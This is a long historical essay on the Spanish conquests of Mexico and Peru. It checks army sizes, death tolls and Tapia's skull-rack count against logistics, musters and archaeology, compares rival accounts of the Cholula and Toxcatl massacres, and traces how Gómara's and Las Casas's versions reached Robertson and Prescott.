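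An army's reported size can also be checked against the food it would have needed. Scriptural Mormonism's *Ross Hassig on Aztec Army Trekking* (2023) reproduces Hassig's estimates that an adult man ate 0.95 kilograms of maize a day and a porter carried 23 kilograms. If the daily ration is rounded to one kilogram, 100,000 men would need 100 tonnes a day, or about 4,350 porter loads.

Hassig cites an Aztec campaign against Coixtlahuaca with 200,000 warriors and 100,000 porters. If the porters carried only maize, each load would feed one porter and two warriors for eight days. The army could then march out for four days before it had to turn back, unless towns along the way fed it, as Aztec tributaries did for passing armies. In a single column, the 300,000 people would stretch for 150 kilometres, but a commander could send them by several roads or on different days.

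The calculation rules out one huge column on one road, but not an army of 100,000 at Tlaxcala, where the men were fighting near home. They could walk in from their own villages with food for the day and go back at night, so they didn't need a baggage train.

For Tlaxcala, population gives a better limit on the size of the army. If a quarter of the people were men fit to fight, an army of 149,000 would have required every such man from a population of about 600,000. Most estimates of Tlaxcala's population are half a million or fewer. Cortés claimed 500,000 households, based on an inspection he had ordered, but he stayed in the city for only about three weeks. He also claimed to have had someone count more than 20,000 houses in a town he had just surprised at daybreak. Díaz's figure of 40,000 or 50,000 would still be a very large army, but the province could have raised it.

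The same test applies to Cortés's count of his allies at Izúcar. He says he sent some 30,000 of them to Huaquechula, that 100,000 had gathered there by the end of the battle, and that after three days' rest more than 120,000 went on with him to Izúcar, four leagues (about 22 kilometres) away. Marching four abreast, 120,000 men would have formed a column 60 kilometres long, so the first men would have reached Izúcar while more than half were still waiting to leave Huaquechula. Feeding 100,000 men for three days would have taken 300 tonnes of maize from a district that, by Cortés's estimate, had ten or twelve thousand households.

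However, Cortés describes the allies as almost covering the country and the mountains as far as he could see, not as marching in a column. They had also just plundered a well-stocked Mexica camp. A great crowd of warriors, porters and people from nearby towns is quite believable, but 120,000 is an estimate by eye of men spread over hills.

At Otumba, the retreating Spaniards beat an army that tried to cut them off from Tlaxcala. Díaz says only that scouts reported fields full of warriors. The Jesuit Francisco Javier Clavijero, in his eighteenth-century *History of Mexico*, rejected the usual figure of 200,000 because it was judged by eye and probably inflated by fear. He thought the men came from Otumba, Teotihuacan and other places nearby. If so, the marching test can't rule out a big army there either, but nobody had counted it.

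David Henige goes further than Hassig and argues that writers who extrapolate from thin data are guessing and that their arithmetic hides it. *Numbers From Nowhere* is mainly about modern estimates of how many people lived in the Americas in 1492, but Henige's objection also applies to a historian who divides 149,000 by three and calls the result an estimate. It applies to Hassig too when he reasons from the 200,000 warriors of the Coixtlahuaca campaign, since that number comes from the same kind of chronicle. Hassig's method is good for finding an upper limit, but Henige is right that once a figure reaches that limit, we have no honest way to work out the true number.

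### The dead of the Noche Triste

The Spanish dead in the flight from Tenochtitlan are easier to check, because the survivors had to turn up somewhere.

Cortés's figure of just over 150 is among the lowest. A probanza that his side made at Tepeaca in 1520 put the number at 200. Juan Cano, who disliked Cortés, had come with Narváez and later married a daughter of Moctezuma. He told the chronicler Oviedo that 1,170 Spaniards and 8,000 allies had died. Muñoz Camargo and Alva Ixtlilxochitl both give the same figures as Gómara, 450 Spaniards and 4,000 allies, so the three probably count as one source.

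Díaz's tally appears in a mailing-list post, *How numerous were Cortes's forces and how diseased the Mexicans?* He writes that nearly 1,400 Spaniards and more than 2,000 Tlaxcalans marched into the city on 24 June 1520, and that over 870 of those Spaniards died or were captured within five days, including at Otumba. He counts another 72 men and five Spanish women from Narváez's party.

The musters support Díaz's higher count of deaths in the flight. About 1,400 or 1,500 Spaniards had landed in Mexico by the summer of 1520. When Cortés reviewed his army at Tlaxcala that December, he had 40 horsemen and 550 foot soldiers, and roughly 180 of these men had arrived since the flight. So about a thousand of the earlier arrivals were missing. Some were in garrisons on the coast and at Tepeaca, some had gone back to Cuba, and others had died in smaller fights, but these groups can't account for the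 rest if only 150 died in the flight. Gómara's 450 also looks low. Díaz's 870 may be somewhat high, but it is much nearer the truth.

Cortés wanted to report a low death toll because he was describing the worst defeat of the war to a king who had not yet approved his command. Díaz gained from a high one, so the muster is stronger evidence for his figure than his own word.

There is no muster for the allies. Cortés writes on one page that the Tlaxcalans with him were "nearly all killed" and on the next that more than 2,000 allies died. Days before the flight, he had more than 3,000 Tlaxcalans in a single attack. The American Historical Association's *Spaniards Learn That the Tlaxcalans Continue to Support Them* reprints Díaz's account, in which the lords of Tlaxcala come out weeping and grieve for "the number of our own people who have been killed with yours". Díaz does not give that number,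 though the lords would have known it.

### How many Spaniards there were

The figure of "five hundred men" is too low even for the first landing. Taladoire (2011) counts more than 850 people aboard Cortés's eleven ships by adding up the chroniclers' figures: 518 foot soldiers, 16 horsemen, 13 men with firearms, 32 crossbowmen, 110 sailors, and about 200 indigenous Cubans and Africans. The sailors became soldiers after Cortés beached the ships. Taladoire also cites skeletons found at Calpulalpan, in Tlaxcala, as proof that Caribbean and African people went inland with the army.

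More Spaniards kept coming:

| Arrival | Spaniards |
|---|---|
| Cortés's fleet, early 1519, with its sailors | about 600 |
| One ship under Francisco de Salcedo, July 1519 | 10 (Díaz) or 60 or more (Gómara) |
| Narváez's army, spring 1520 | about 900, or 1,400 (Díaz) |
| Small ships from Cuba, Jamaica and Spain, later in 1520 | about 180 |
| Ships that brought the royal treasurer Julián de Alderete, early 1521 | about 200 |

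The total is between 1,900 and 2,500 men. Many of them had meant to arrest Cortés or to settle somewhere else. Some of the small ships were carrying supplies to Narváez because their captains didn't know that he had lost, and others belonged to a rival expedition to Pánuco. Cortés was lucky, but he was also very good at persuading new arrivals to join him.

When Cortés mustered his men at Texcoco at the end of April 1521, he had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 men with swords and shields. So about 900 Spaniards began the siege of Tenochtitlan. At least a thousand others had already died, gone home or taken up posts elsewhere.

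### The siege

In May 1521 Cortés divided the army into three, and both he and Díaz say how many men went with each captain. They nearly agree on the Spaniards, who had been counted by roll call, with about 150 foot soldiers in each division. Nobody had called a roll of the allies. Cortés gives 25,000, 20,000 and 30,000 for them, about three times Díaz's total, while Díaz gives roughly 8,000 for each division.

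Díaz's figure may not be a count either. Nahuas counted in twenties, so 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20) was a round number, and their word for it, *xiquipilli*, also meant a large division of an army. Díaz may have been repeating what Nahua captains called their units, whatever their actual strength.

Before the siege, indigenous labourers dug a canal to float the thirteen ships from Texcoco to the lake. According to *Masters of the Land*, both Cervantes de Salazar and Alva Ixtlilxochitl claim that 400,000 people worked on it, and modern historians tend to think the figure inflated. Cortés reported that more than 8,000 people worked on it every day for fifty days. Someone probably multiplied 8,000 workers by fifty days and mistook the result, 400,000 days of work, for the number of people.

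Gómara says only about fifty Spaniards died in the siege. Cortés admitted losing 35 or 40 in one defeat on the causeway at the end of June, and Díaz thought the Mexica had carried off more than sixty alive that day. If Díaz is right, the Spanish lost more men in that one afternoon than Gómara counts for the whole three-month siege.

The number of Mexica dead cannot be established. Cortés reported 12,000 "killed and captured" on one day near the end and 40,000 on another, so both figures include prisoners. He wrote that more than 50,000 others died of hunger, stench and salty water. Together these come to more than 102,000, which may be the source of Gómara's 100,000, although Gómara says his figure excludes victims of hunger and disease. Alva Ixtlilxochitl gives 240,000 Mexica dead and 30,000 on the Texcocan side. A higher Texcocan toll strengthened the claim of their prince's descendants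 to reward from the crown. His Mexica figure exceeds even high estimates of the city's population, which are around 200,000. It is not strictly impossible, because refugees and warriors from the lake towns had crowded in, but he had no way of knowing the number.

### Cajamarca

| What the writer counted | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Men in Atahualpa's camp | over 30,000 | Xerez |
| Men who came into the square with him | 5,000 or 6,000 | Hernando Pizarro |
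| Andean dead | 2,000, besides the wounded | Xerez |
| Andean dead | 6,000 or 7,000 | Mena |
| Andean dead | nearly all of more than 10,000 | Titu Cusi |

One of the Spaniards wrote that Hernando had put the camp at 40,000 only to keep up the men's courage, and that it really held more than 80,000. All these figures come from men looking at a mass of tents the day before they expected to fight for their lives. The army was certainly large, since it had just won a civil war, but it stayed outside the town, so the number in the square matters more for understanding the ambush.

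Xerez's count of the dead is the most believable. He says the fight lasted little more than half an hour because the sun was already setting. Even his 2,000 dead would mean about twelve for each Spaniard. That could have happened, since people crushed one another at the exits of the walled square and horsemen chased the rest across the plain. Mena's figure would mean nearly forty for each Spaniard, and more dead than Hernando saw enter the square. Titu Cusi was describing an atrocity against his own family almost forty years later, whereas Xerez wanted a glorious victory and had no obvious reason to understate the number killed.

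The figure of 168 Spaniards is easier to check. Xerez counted 62 horsemen and 106 men on foot. In mid-1533 a notary recorded each man's name and share when the company divided Atahualpa's ransom, and James Lockhart built *The Men of Cajamarca* (1972) on that roll. A horseman's standard share was about 8,880 pesos of gold and 362 marks of silver, and a foot soldier's was about half that. A false name would have reduced everyone else's share, and no man who had been in the square would have let the notary leave him off. Almagro had arrived in April with some 150 more men, who received very little and would have been glad to expose a cheat. Lockhart also traced the men through contracts, wills and other papers, where many appear under the same names.

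The roll lists only those with a right to a share. It leaves out enslaved Africans, indigenous servants from Central America and the interpreters. So 168 is a sound count of the Spanish company, but Pizarro's side included more people than that.

### Tapia's 136,000 skulls

Andrés de Tapia claimed that the great skull rack in Tenochtitlan, the *Huey Tzompantli*, held 136,000 heads, not counting those in two towers built of skulls and mortar. He said that he and another soldier, Gonzalo de Umbría, counted the poles and multiplied by five heads to a pole. That implies 27,200 poles, which two Spaniards in the middle of the city are unlikely to have counted one by one. They more likely counted the poles in one section and multiplied to estimate the total.

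Archaeologists from Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History (INAH) found part of the skull rack in 2015 under a house behind the cathedral. According to La Jornada de Oriente's *Huei Tzompantli, una práctica que sostenía la visión del mundo mexica*, they uncovered a platform measuring 35 by 12 metres and a round tower of skulls 4.7 metres across, which they identify as one of the two towers Tapia described. The find supports his description of the building.

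Excavators had found 484 skulls before they uncovered the 119 described in Mexico News Daily's *Another 119 skulls discovered in Aztec skull tower in Tenochtitlán*. OVR News' *Mexico City's Huei Tzompantli Housed Skulls* (2026), citing a La Jornada article from that May, gives the latest published total as 665 individuals, about half of one per cent of Tapia's number. INAH's *A 10 años del hallazgo del Huei Tzompantli de Tenochtitlan* (2025) confirms that digging at the site has ended, but the archaeologists also recovered some 11,000 fragments, and work on these could still change the total.

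Lorena Vázquez of *Crónica* (2026) explains that the excavators have found only the north-east corner of the structure, along with holes for the wooden posts. Most of the skulls come from the tower, which Tapia left out of his count. The heads he did count hung on a wooden frame that no longer exists, so the excavation does not show that he exaggerated two hundredfold.

The platform's size gives a better check. Suppose five heads took up a metre of pole, the poles were stacked 25 centimetres apart, and the frame was five metres high. A single row of posts along the 35-metre side would hold 3,500 heads. Twelve such rows, one for every metre of the platform's width, would hold 42,000. To hold Tapia's 136,000, the frame would have to be about 16 metres high. These spacings are guesses, and closer packing would raise the result. Tapia was defending a conquest that Spaniards justified partly by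 pointing to human sacrifice. His number was probably several times too high, but the rack could still have held tens of thousands of heads.

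## Comparing rival accounts of the Cholula and Toxcatl massacres

Spaniards and their allies killed large numbers of people gathered in an enclosed courtyard at Cholula in October 1519, and did so again at Tenochtitlan in May 1520. Both times the Spaniards claimed they struck first because the victims were about to attack them. Hardly anyone denied the killings, so the dispute is mostly over whether an attack was actually planned.

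### Cholula, October 1519

Cholula was a rich city and a place of pilgrimage, allied with Moctezuma and hostile to Tlaxcala. In Bautista y Lugo's reconstruction (*Morir de mala muerte*, 2019), Moctezuma's messengers proposed in early October that the Spaniards go to Cholula. The Tlaxcalans warned Cortés that Moctezuma had prepared an ambush, but he went anyway, and on 12 October the city's priests came out to receive him. Most of his allies waited outside for a prearranged signal.

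On 18 October, the day he had chosen to leave, Cortés called the city's leading men into courtyards where thousands of Cholulans had assembled to carry his baggage. He accused the lords of treachery and had them tied up and killed in front of Moctezuma's messengers. The porters tried to run, but soldiers had closed the exits. When the guns went off, the Tlaxcalans and Cempoalans stormed the city, looted its houses and burned its temples.

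Cortés gave his reasons for the Cholula massacre a year later, in the Second Letter. A Cholulan woman had told Malintzin that Moctezuma's soldiers were close by and that the Cholulans meant to kill the Spaniards, and had offered to hide her. Cortés questioned several Cholulans, who confirmed the story. He had also seen blocked streets and stones piled on the roofs, and heard that 50,000 of Moctezuma's men were waiting outside the city. He therefore attacked first, and some 3,000 people died within a few hours.

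In Bernal Díaz's version, the woman is a lord's elderly wife who wants the young and wealthy Malintzin to marry her son. Malintzin pretends to agree and gets the details of the plot out of her. In the account by Andrés de Tapia, a captain loyal to Cortés, a lord's wife also gives the warning, but out of affection. Gómara used Tapia's account and Díaz read Gómara, so the later versions of this scene are not independent.

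Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia had passed through Cholula a few weeks before the massacre, when Cortés sent him and Pedro de Alvarado to Moctezuma with gifts. In 1529 he led the accusers at Cortés's residencia. They argued that the Cholulans had received the Spaniards in peace and fed them, that the rumours of an ambush were false, and that Cortés had killed 20,000 people without cause.

Cortés replied in 1534 with a very long list of questions and 26 witnesses, among them relatives, old comrades and the Franciscan Motolinía. All of them supported the suspicion of an ambush, though Motolinía had reached Mexico only in 1524. Bautista y Lugo notes that neither side disputed the scale of the killing and that the case ended without a sentence.

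Las Casas, a friar who was not at Cholula, accused the Spaniards of staging a "punishment" to spread fear through the country. He wrote that most of the dead were porters. According to Mexica Podcast, the friar Francisco de Aguilar, a former conquistador, remembered the victims as porters and men who had brought water, and the Dominican historian Diego Durán wrote that they had been bringing supplies.

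The Nahua writers of Book 12 of the Florentine Codex blamed the Tlaxcalans for the Cholula massacre. *Mexica Account of Cholula Massacre* (Fitch, 2004) introduces their chapter on it, in which the Tlaxcalans persuade the Spaniards to attack Cholula, their old enemy. Muñoz Camargo, writing for Tlaxcala, blamed the Cholulans. In his account, they flayed the face and arms of a Tlaxcalan envoy, who died of his injuries, and the Tlaxcalans asked Cortés to avenge him. The American Historical Association points out that Muñoz Camargo was born in 1529, ten years after the massacre.

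| Who speaks | When | Interest | Blames | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | 1520 | Needed a lawful reason for the attack | Cholulans and Moctezuma | 3,000 |
| Vázquez de Tapia | 1529 | Led the case against Cortés | Cortés | 20,000 |
| Cortés's 26 witnesses | 1534 | Friends, relatives and allies | Cholulans | Accept that it was a great many |
| Las Casas | 1542 | Campaigned against the conquests | Cortés | 5,000 or 6,000 porters and over 100 lords |
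| Andrés de Tapia | 1540s | Loyal to Cortés | Cholulans and Moctezuma | No total |
| Florentine Codex | About 1555–1577 | Mexica hostility to Tlaxcala | Tlaxcalans | No total |
| Bernal Díaz | By 1568 | Defended the conquerors against Las Casas | Cholulans and Moctezuma | No total |
| Muñoz Camargo | By 1585 | Tlaxcala's reputation and privileges | Cholulans | No total |

### Was there a plot at Cholula?

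Cortés and his accusers agreed that the Cholulans had let the Spaniards in peacefully, that Cortés had killed their lords, and that thousands of people had died. These facts are secure. Cortés's figure of 3,000 dead is an estimate, but it is probably nearer the truth than the 20,000 his enemies produced for a court case. Only people with an interest in the matter vouch for the woman's warning, the hidden Mexica army and the murdered envoy.

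The woman spoke to Malintzin in Nahuatl, which none of the Spaniards understood. Cortés, Díaz and Andrés de Tapia therefore all depend on Malintzin for what the woman said. The prisoners who confirmed her story were held by men who already believed it. The stones and blocked streets are better evidence, but Cortés admits that the Tlaxcalans had told him to expect such signs. The Cholulans also had good reason to prepare their defences, because thousands of their enemies were camped outside the city.

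The story of the 50,000 soldiers is the least believable part. If they were there, they did nothing while their allies' city burned and then let the Spaniards stay for almost two more weeks.

Díaz offers some evidence from the Cholulans themselves. He claims that the first Franciscans in Mexico questioned the city's priests and old men, who were said to have confirmed that there had been a plot. Motolinía's testimony for Cortés makes it believable that the friars asked. But the friars admired Cortés, and the people they questioned were by then living under Spanish rule.

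Enemies of the Tlaxcalans accused them of manipulating Cortés, and Cortés supports part of the charge by reporting their warnings. The Tlaxcalans also had a motive. Ross Hassig argues that Cholula had been on their side until shortly before the Spaniards came, when it went over to the Mexica. Muñoz Camargo didn't deny that the Tlaxcalans had wanted the attack, but he said they had cause. His story of a murdered envoy is hard to accept, because killing an ambassador was a recognised reason for war and Cortés, who needed such a reason, never mentions the murder. But Cortés had gone to Cholula against the Tlaxcalans' advice, so he was not simply doing what they told him.

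The way Cortés carried out the killings supports Las Casas's charge that he meant to spread terror. He killed the lords in front of the men who would report to Moctezuma, and the month before he had cut off the hands of some fifty Tlaxcalans. But he could have both believed in the plot and wanted to frighten Moctezuma. Panic is the least likely explanation, because Cortés assembled his victims, had the exits closed and arranged a signal with his allies, whereas frightened men might have fought their way out of the city.

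The evidence that Cortés planned the Cholula massacre is very strong. He probably acted on suspicions encouraged by the Tlaxcalans and wanted to make an example of the city. The Cholulans may have discussed attacking him, but nobody has produced good evidence that they had decided to.

The Tlaxcalans and Cempoalans also did much of the killing, though this is now often forgotten. Patheos' *When the Cholulteca Folded onto the Earth* describes how Cholula marked the 500th anniversary with a story of innocent townspeople and brutal Castilians that left out Cortés's thousands of indigenous allies.

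### Toxcatl, May 1520

Alvarado had about eighty Spaniards to guard Moctezuma while Cortés was away fighting Narváez. Toxcatl was one of the greatest festivals of the Mexica year. García Añoveros (2000), in *Pedro de Alvarado, un conquistador extremeño*, dates the massacre to 16 May and notes that Tlaxcalans took part alongside the Spaniards.

Book 12 has the fullest description, which León-Portilla (2013) prints in Spanish translation in *La matanza del Templo Mayor en la fiesta de Tóxcatl*. While women ground seeds in the temple courtyard, armed Spaniards walked among them and stared into their faces. The Mexica shaped the seed dough into a figure of their god Huitzilopochtli and dressed it in feathers, gold and turquoise.

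The next day the great captains led the dance and younger warriors followed. At the height of the singing, Spaniards blocked the gates, cut off a drummer's arms and then his head, and attacked the dancers with swords and lances. A few people survived by hiding in a building or lying among the dead.

The sources differ on who wanted the festival, which matters because a Spanish request would suggest that Alvarado set a trap. In Magaloni (2020), the Mexica ask permission and Alvarado agrees, even showing interest. The Mexica also ask in León-Portilla's edition of Book 12, but the translator supplied the words "the Mexica", which appear in brackets. In 1585 Sahagún revised his Spanish version and wrote that the festival took place at Alvarado's urging. He compared Alvarado to Eve in the Garden of Eden, so by then he was drawing a religious lesson from the event. In the Codex Aubin, written by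 a Tenochca, Moctezuma asks Cortés before Cortés leaves, and then asks again, this time to Alvarado. The Mexica would have wanted to hold Toxcatl in any year, so Alvarado probably took advantage of the festival rather than inventing it.

The Codex Aubin also describes a warning from the warrior Ecatzin, who reminds Moctezuma how the Spaniards trapped the Cholulans in their courtyard and proposes keeping weapons hidden nearby. Moctezuma answers that they are not at war. When the attack comes, the Mexica have only sticks. The writer knew the outcome and may have embellished the scene, but he had no reason to help Alvarado by inventing talk of hidden weapons.

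Durán, who worked from a Nahua history around 1580, blamed both Cortés and Alvarado for the Toxcatl massacre. He wrongly placed Cortés back in the city when it happened.

### Alvarado's trial

The new high court in Mexico City held Alvarado's residencia in 1529. The court's president, Nuño de Guzmán, was an enemy of Cortés and had little sympathy for his captains. The Toxcatl massacre was the fifth charge. According to Ramírez (2001), in *Noticias históricas de Pedro de Alvarado*, other charges concerned the looting of Moctezuma's cacao stores and Alvarado's wearing of a knight's cross without being a knight. He had found the cross sewn to an old tunic from his uncle.

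The court also charged him over the Noche Triste. In legend, he heroically vaulted across a gap in the causeway on his lance, but his accusers said he deserted the men behind him when he crossed.

INEHRM (2019), a Mexican government institute for history, has reissued Ignacio Rayón's 1847 edition of the trial papers. Rayón found the manuscript in the national archive, in a bundle marked "useless papers". To save space, he left out the answers in which witnesses said they knew nothing about a question. Readers who miss the gaps in his numbering will think the witnesses supported the charges more fully than they did.

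In *Pedro de Alvarado y la Matanza de Tóxcatl*, Olivier (2020) compares what the conquistadors swore in court. Alvarado's defence had several steps:

1. The Mexica had stopped bringing food and were beating the Spaniards' servants.
2. He saw people about to be sacrificed in front of Huitzilopochtli. One of them told him that the Mexica meant to put the god back on top of the great temple, throw out the image of the Virgin that stood there, and kill the Spaniards.
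3. A man called Hernando, from Texcoco, added that the prisoners in the Spanish quarters had hidden weapons, and that Moctezuma kept a gilded club under his bed.
4. Moctezuma refused to stop the Mexica from raising the idol, so Alvarado went to the temple himself. The Mexica attacked him there, wounded him badly and killed a Spaniard.

Alvarado turned the massacre into a fight that the Mexica had started. He said nothing about blocked gates or dead dancers.

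Vázquez de Tapia, who had been in Alvarado's garrison, testified that the evidence of a plot came from torture. Alvarado took three men who stood beside the idols and had burning coals put on the stomach of one, who died without confessing. The others "said what he wanted". The interpreting was also unreliable. Francisco, an indigenous man whom Grijalva's expedition had carried off, only ever answered "Yes, sir" when the Spaniards asked him whether the prisoners were saying that war would begin in ten days.

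Vázquez de Tapia added that the Spaniards killed several lords who were with Moctezuma. Alvarado came back bleeding and told Moctezuma to look at what his vassals had done. Moctezuma replied that they would have done nothing if Alvarado had not started it.

Juan Álvarez, a witness for Velázquez's inquiry against Cortés in 1521, also described the torture. In his version, two men the Mexica had dressed as gods confessed that an attack would follow the festival. He swore that Alvarado came back from the temple boasting of two or three thousand dead. By his account, Alvarado said that the Spaniards had begun first because the Mexica were going to attack, and that between scoundrels "he who attacks first wins".

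### What Cortés left out

Cortés told the king that the Mexica had risen and besieged his garrison, but not that Alvarado had killed their nobles first. Smarthistory's *Competing Histories* describes his letters as justifying the massacre, but Olivier is right that they never mention it. The omission is significant because Cortés certainly knew of the massacre and the king would have wanted to know why the city rebelled. Cortés was blaming Velázquez and Narváez for his troubles, and reporting a massacre by his own chosen deputy would have weakened that case.

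Díaz, who came back to the city with Cortés, remembered him angrily telling Alvarado that it was "very badly done", a great folly and not very truthful. Gómara was also franker than Cortés. In the passage that the American Historical Association publishes as *López de Gómara on Mexica Rebellion*, he lists several reasons people gave for the rising, such as freeing Moctezuma, recovering the gold and driving out the Tlaxcalans, but he calls the killings at the festival the main one.

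| Who speaks | When | Interest | Blames | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | 1520 | Had appointed Alvarado | The Mexica, for the rising | Leaves out the massacre |
| Juan Álvarez | 1521 | Witness against Cortés | Alvarado | 2,000 or 3,000, quoting Alvarado |
| Vázquez de Tapia | 1529 | Hostile witness at the trial | Alvarado | Dancers, and lords held with Moctezuma |
| Alvarado | 1529 | Defendant | The Mexica | One Spaniard |
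| Las Casas | 1542 | Campaigned against the conquests | Alvarado | Over 2,000 |
| Gómara | 1552 | Cortés's biographer | Alvarado | Over 600 nobles at the dance |
| Florentine Codex | About 1555–1577 | Mexica of Tlatelolco | The Spaniards | No total |
| Codex Aubin | 1560s–1570s | Mexica of Tenochtitlan | The Spaniards, and Moctezuma's trust in them | No total |
| Bernal Díaz | By 1568 | Veteran defending the conquerors | Alvarado | No total |
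| Durán | About 1580 | Friar using a Nahua history | Alvarado and Cortés | Thousands |

### Why did Alvarado attack?

Spanish and Nahua accounts, except Alvarado's, agree that the Spaniards attacked people at a religious dance and that the city rose up because of it. Alvarado's Spanish enemies and Nahua writers from both Mexica cities describe the attack in much the same way, even though the Spanish court papers were still unpublished when the Nahuas wrote. This agreement makes the testimony about as good as any on the conquest.

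The death toll is less certain. Roughly half of Alvarado's eighty men stayed behind with Moctezuma, so the other forty would have had to kill at least fifty people each to reach 2,000. Either the Tlaxcalans did much of the killing or Alvarado was boasting. Several hundred dead is a safe minimum.

Olivier argues that historians have been too quick to dismiss the plot. The Mexica were feared warriors, their enemies had just divided their forces, and Toxcatl included the symbolic death and rebirth of the king. He thinks the festival would have been the ideal moment to free Moctezuma and sacrifice the Spaniards, and that treating the Mexica as helpless victims is rather insulting.

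His argument makes a plot plausible, but it is not evidence of one. The confessions came from torture and leading questions. Álvarez was hostile to Alvarado's side and still reported a confession, which makes it likely that the prisoners said it, but not that it was true. Crowding the best warriors into a walled courtyard without weapons would also have been a strange way to prepare a rising, though by Álvarez's account they were to attack only afterwards.

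Alvarado's story about the idol may be partly true. In Book 12 the Mexica make a figure of Huitzilopochtli for the festival but "no longer" take it up to its pyramid, which implies that they normally did. Alvarado could well have seen preparations to raise it. If he was frightened, he could have mistaken a quarrel over whose image stood on the temple for a plan to kill the Spaniards.

Alva Ixtlilxochitl blamed the Tlaxcalans for the Toxcatl massacre too. He wrote that they remembered how many of their people the Mexica had sacrificed at this festival, wanted plunder, and told Alvarado a false story of a rising. The eighteenth-century historian Clavijero also thought the Tlaxcalans had deceived Alvarado. They had a motive, but the evidence against them is weaker than it is for Cholula, because Alva Ixtlilxochitl wrote some eighty years later for Texcoco, and Alvarado didn't claim at his trial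 that they had deceived him, when it might have helped him.

Las Casas blamed the Toxcatl massacre on greed. According to Gómara, the Spaniards did strip the dead of their jewels, but they could have done that whatever their reason for attacking. Díaz rejected greed as the motive and thought Alvarado wanted to frighten the Mexica out of making war on him. He added the saying that whoever attacks wins, and remarked that this time it had turned out much worse. Álvarez had attributed nearly the same proverb to Alvarado, in testimony that Díaz is unlikely to have read.

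Fear best explains the Toxcatl massacre, but Alvarado did not act in a sudden panic, since he had time to torture prisoners and block the gates. He had a few dozen men in a hostile city, and there was a risk that Narváez would defeat Cortés. He probably believed an attack was coming and may have used the Cholula massacre as a model.

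## How the story passed from Gómara and Las Casas to Prescott and Diamond

The testimony against Alvarado was not printed until 1847, so for three centuries most readers learned about the conquest from histories. Two of the most influential books came out in Spain in 1552. Francisco López de Gómara praised the conquerors in his *Historia de las Indias y conquista de México*. The Dominican Bartolomé de las Casas accused them of killing millions in his *Brevísima relación de la destrucción de las Indias* ("Very Brief Account of the Destruction of the Indies"). Las Casas addressed his book to Prince Philip, who was governing Spain for his father, Charles V, and had licensed Gómara's book.

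### Gómara and his sources

Gómara was a priest and classical scholar who spent most of the 1530s in Italy and never crossed the Atlantic. León Cázares (2012), in *Francisco López de Gómara*, thinks he met Cortés on Charles V's failed expedition against Algiers in 1541. By 1545 Gómara was writing about Cortés. Las Casas claimed that Gómara was Cortés's chaplain and servant and wrote only what his master dictated. Two recent historians, Juan Miralles and Nora Jiménez, doubt that Gómara ever served Cortés, whose will does not mention him. León Cázares believes Las Casas, partly because an old friar who feared God's judgement was unlikely to lie, but this is a weak reason because he could have been misinformed.

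Gómara could copy Cortés from the printed letters without living in his house. Wagner, in *Francisco López de Gomara and his Works*, finds that Gómara used the letters extensively and also put nearly all of Andrés de Tapia's account into his book.

One phrase in Gómara may even come from the letter Cortés claimed to have sent from Veracruz in 1519. In 1605 the friar José de Sigüenza wrote that he owned that letter, and that Cortés had borrowed money and bought "two ships, six horses, and much clothing". Gómara has the same words, but Cortés never mentioned the purchase in his later lawsuits. Wagner concludes that Gómara copied the lost letter and changed "I" to "he". But Gómara's book had been in print for fifty years by 1605, so Sigüenza could have taken the phrase from him. Either way, the two books count as only one source for the purchase.

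Gómara's portrait of Cortés was not entirely flattering. He described Cortés's mother as hard and stingy, and his closing character sketch called Cortés jealous at home and bold in other men's houses. The 1554 edition dropped both passages. Wagner suspects that Cortés's son Martín wanted them removed, and says that Martín paid Gómara 500 ducats in 1553. León Cázares, using documents published since, says that Martín owed the money for the book itself and that Gómara never managed to collect it.

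Philip banned the book less than a year after it appeared. In October 1553 he stopped its export to the Americas, and in November he ordered officials to collect every copy. Printers and booksellers who disobeyed faced a fine of 200,000 maravedís, and anyone who kept or read the book faced a fine of 10,000. The only reason he gave was that it was not fitting for people to sell or read it.

Historians have attributed Philip's ban on Gómara's book to Martín Cortés, to Las Casas, to its praise of a conqueror who had died out of favour, and to its frank remarks about royal policy. Wagner also suggested that Philip was targeting a single edition, which a printer in Medina del Campo had published without a licence that August. The timing fits, but a missing licence doesn't explain why Philip fined readers. León Cázares thinks several of these reasons contributed. The crown was trying to control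 the conquerors and their heirs, who had recently rebelled in Peru, and Gómara had told Charles that his subjects won the Indies while he was busy with other wars.

The ban kept the book from being reprinted in Castile, and after 1554 nobody in Spain got permission to print it until 1749. The ban had little effect abroad. Four editions came out in Antwerp in 1554, followed by translations into Italian (1556), French (1568) and English (1578). Copies also reached the Americas, where Bernal Díaz disputed the book in Guatemala and Cervantes de Salazar copied from it in Mexico.

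### From Solís to Prescott

Three later historians made Gómara's kind of story into popular literature. Like Gómara, they never saw Mexico. Their treatments of a remark by Cuauhtemoc show how each used his sources.

After the siege, Spaniards burned the feet of Cuauhtemoc and another lord to make them say where the gold was. In Gómara's account, the other lord looked to Cuauhtemoc for pity, and Cuauhtemoc asked if he was enjoying "some pleasure or bath" himself.

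Antonio de Solís, a playwright who became royal chronicler of the Indies, published his *Historia de la conquista de México* in 1684. It ends with Cortés's victory and the capture of Cuauhtemoc, so it omits Cuauhtemoc's torture and his hanging on the way to Honduras. Solís may have meant to continue, since another writer later published a sequel. Europeans read Solís's elegant book for more than a century.

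William Robertson, a Scottish clergyman and head of Edinburgh University, put the torture back into the story in his *History of America* (1777). In his version Cuauhtemoc asks, "Am I now reposing on a bed of flowers?" Gómara's version has no flowers. Mexicans today usually quote the line with a bed of roses.

Robertson also helped make the army seem tiny. He took its numbers from Díaz, who gave 508 soldiers, 109 sailors and 16 horses. He left out the two hundred Cubans whom Gómara had counted on the same ships, and added that Cortés set out with this "slender" force against a monarch whose lands were larger than all of Spain's.

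William Hickling Prescott, a nearly blind historian in Boston, published his *History of the Conquest of Mexico* in 1843 and his *History of the Conquest of Peru* in 1847. He employed copyists in Spain and read far more unpublished material than Robertson had. He restored Gómara's "bath" in place of the "flowers", quoted the Spanish in a note, and remarked that the literal version was less poetical. According to Wagner, he named Gómara and Díaz as his two main sources for Mexico, though he later called Díaz unreliable.

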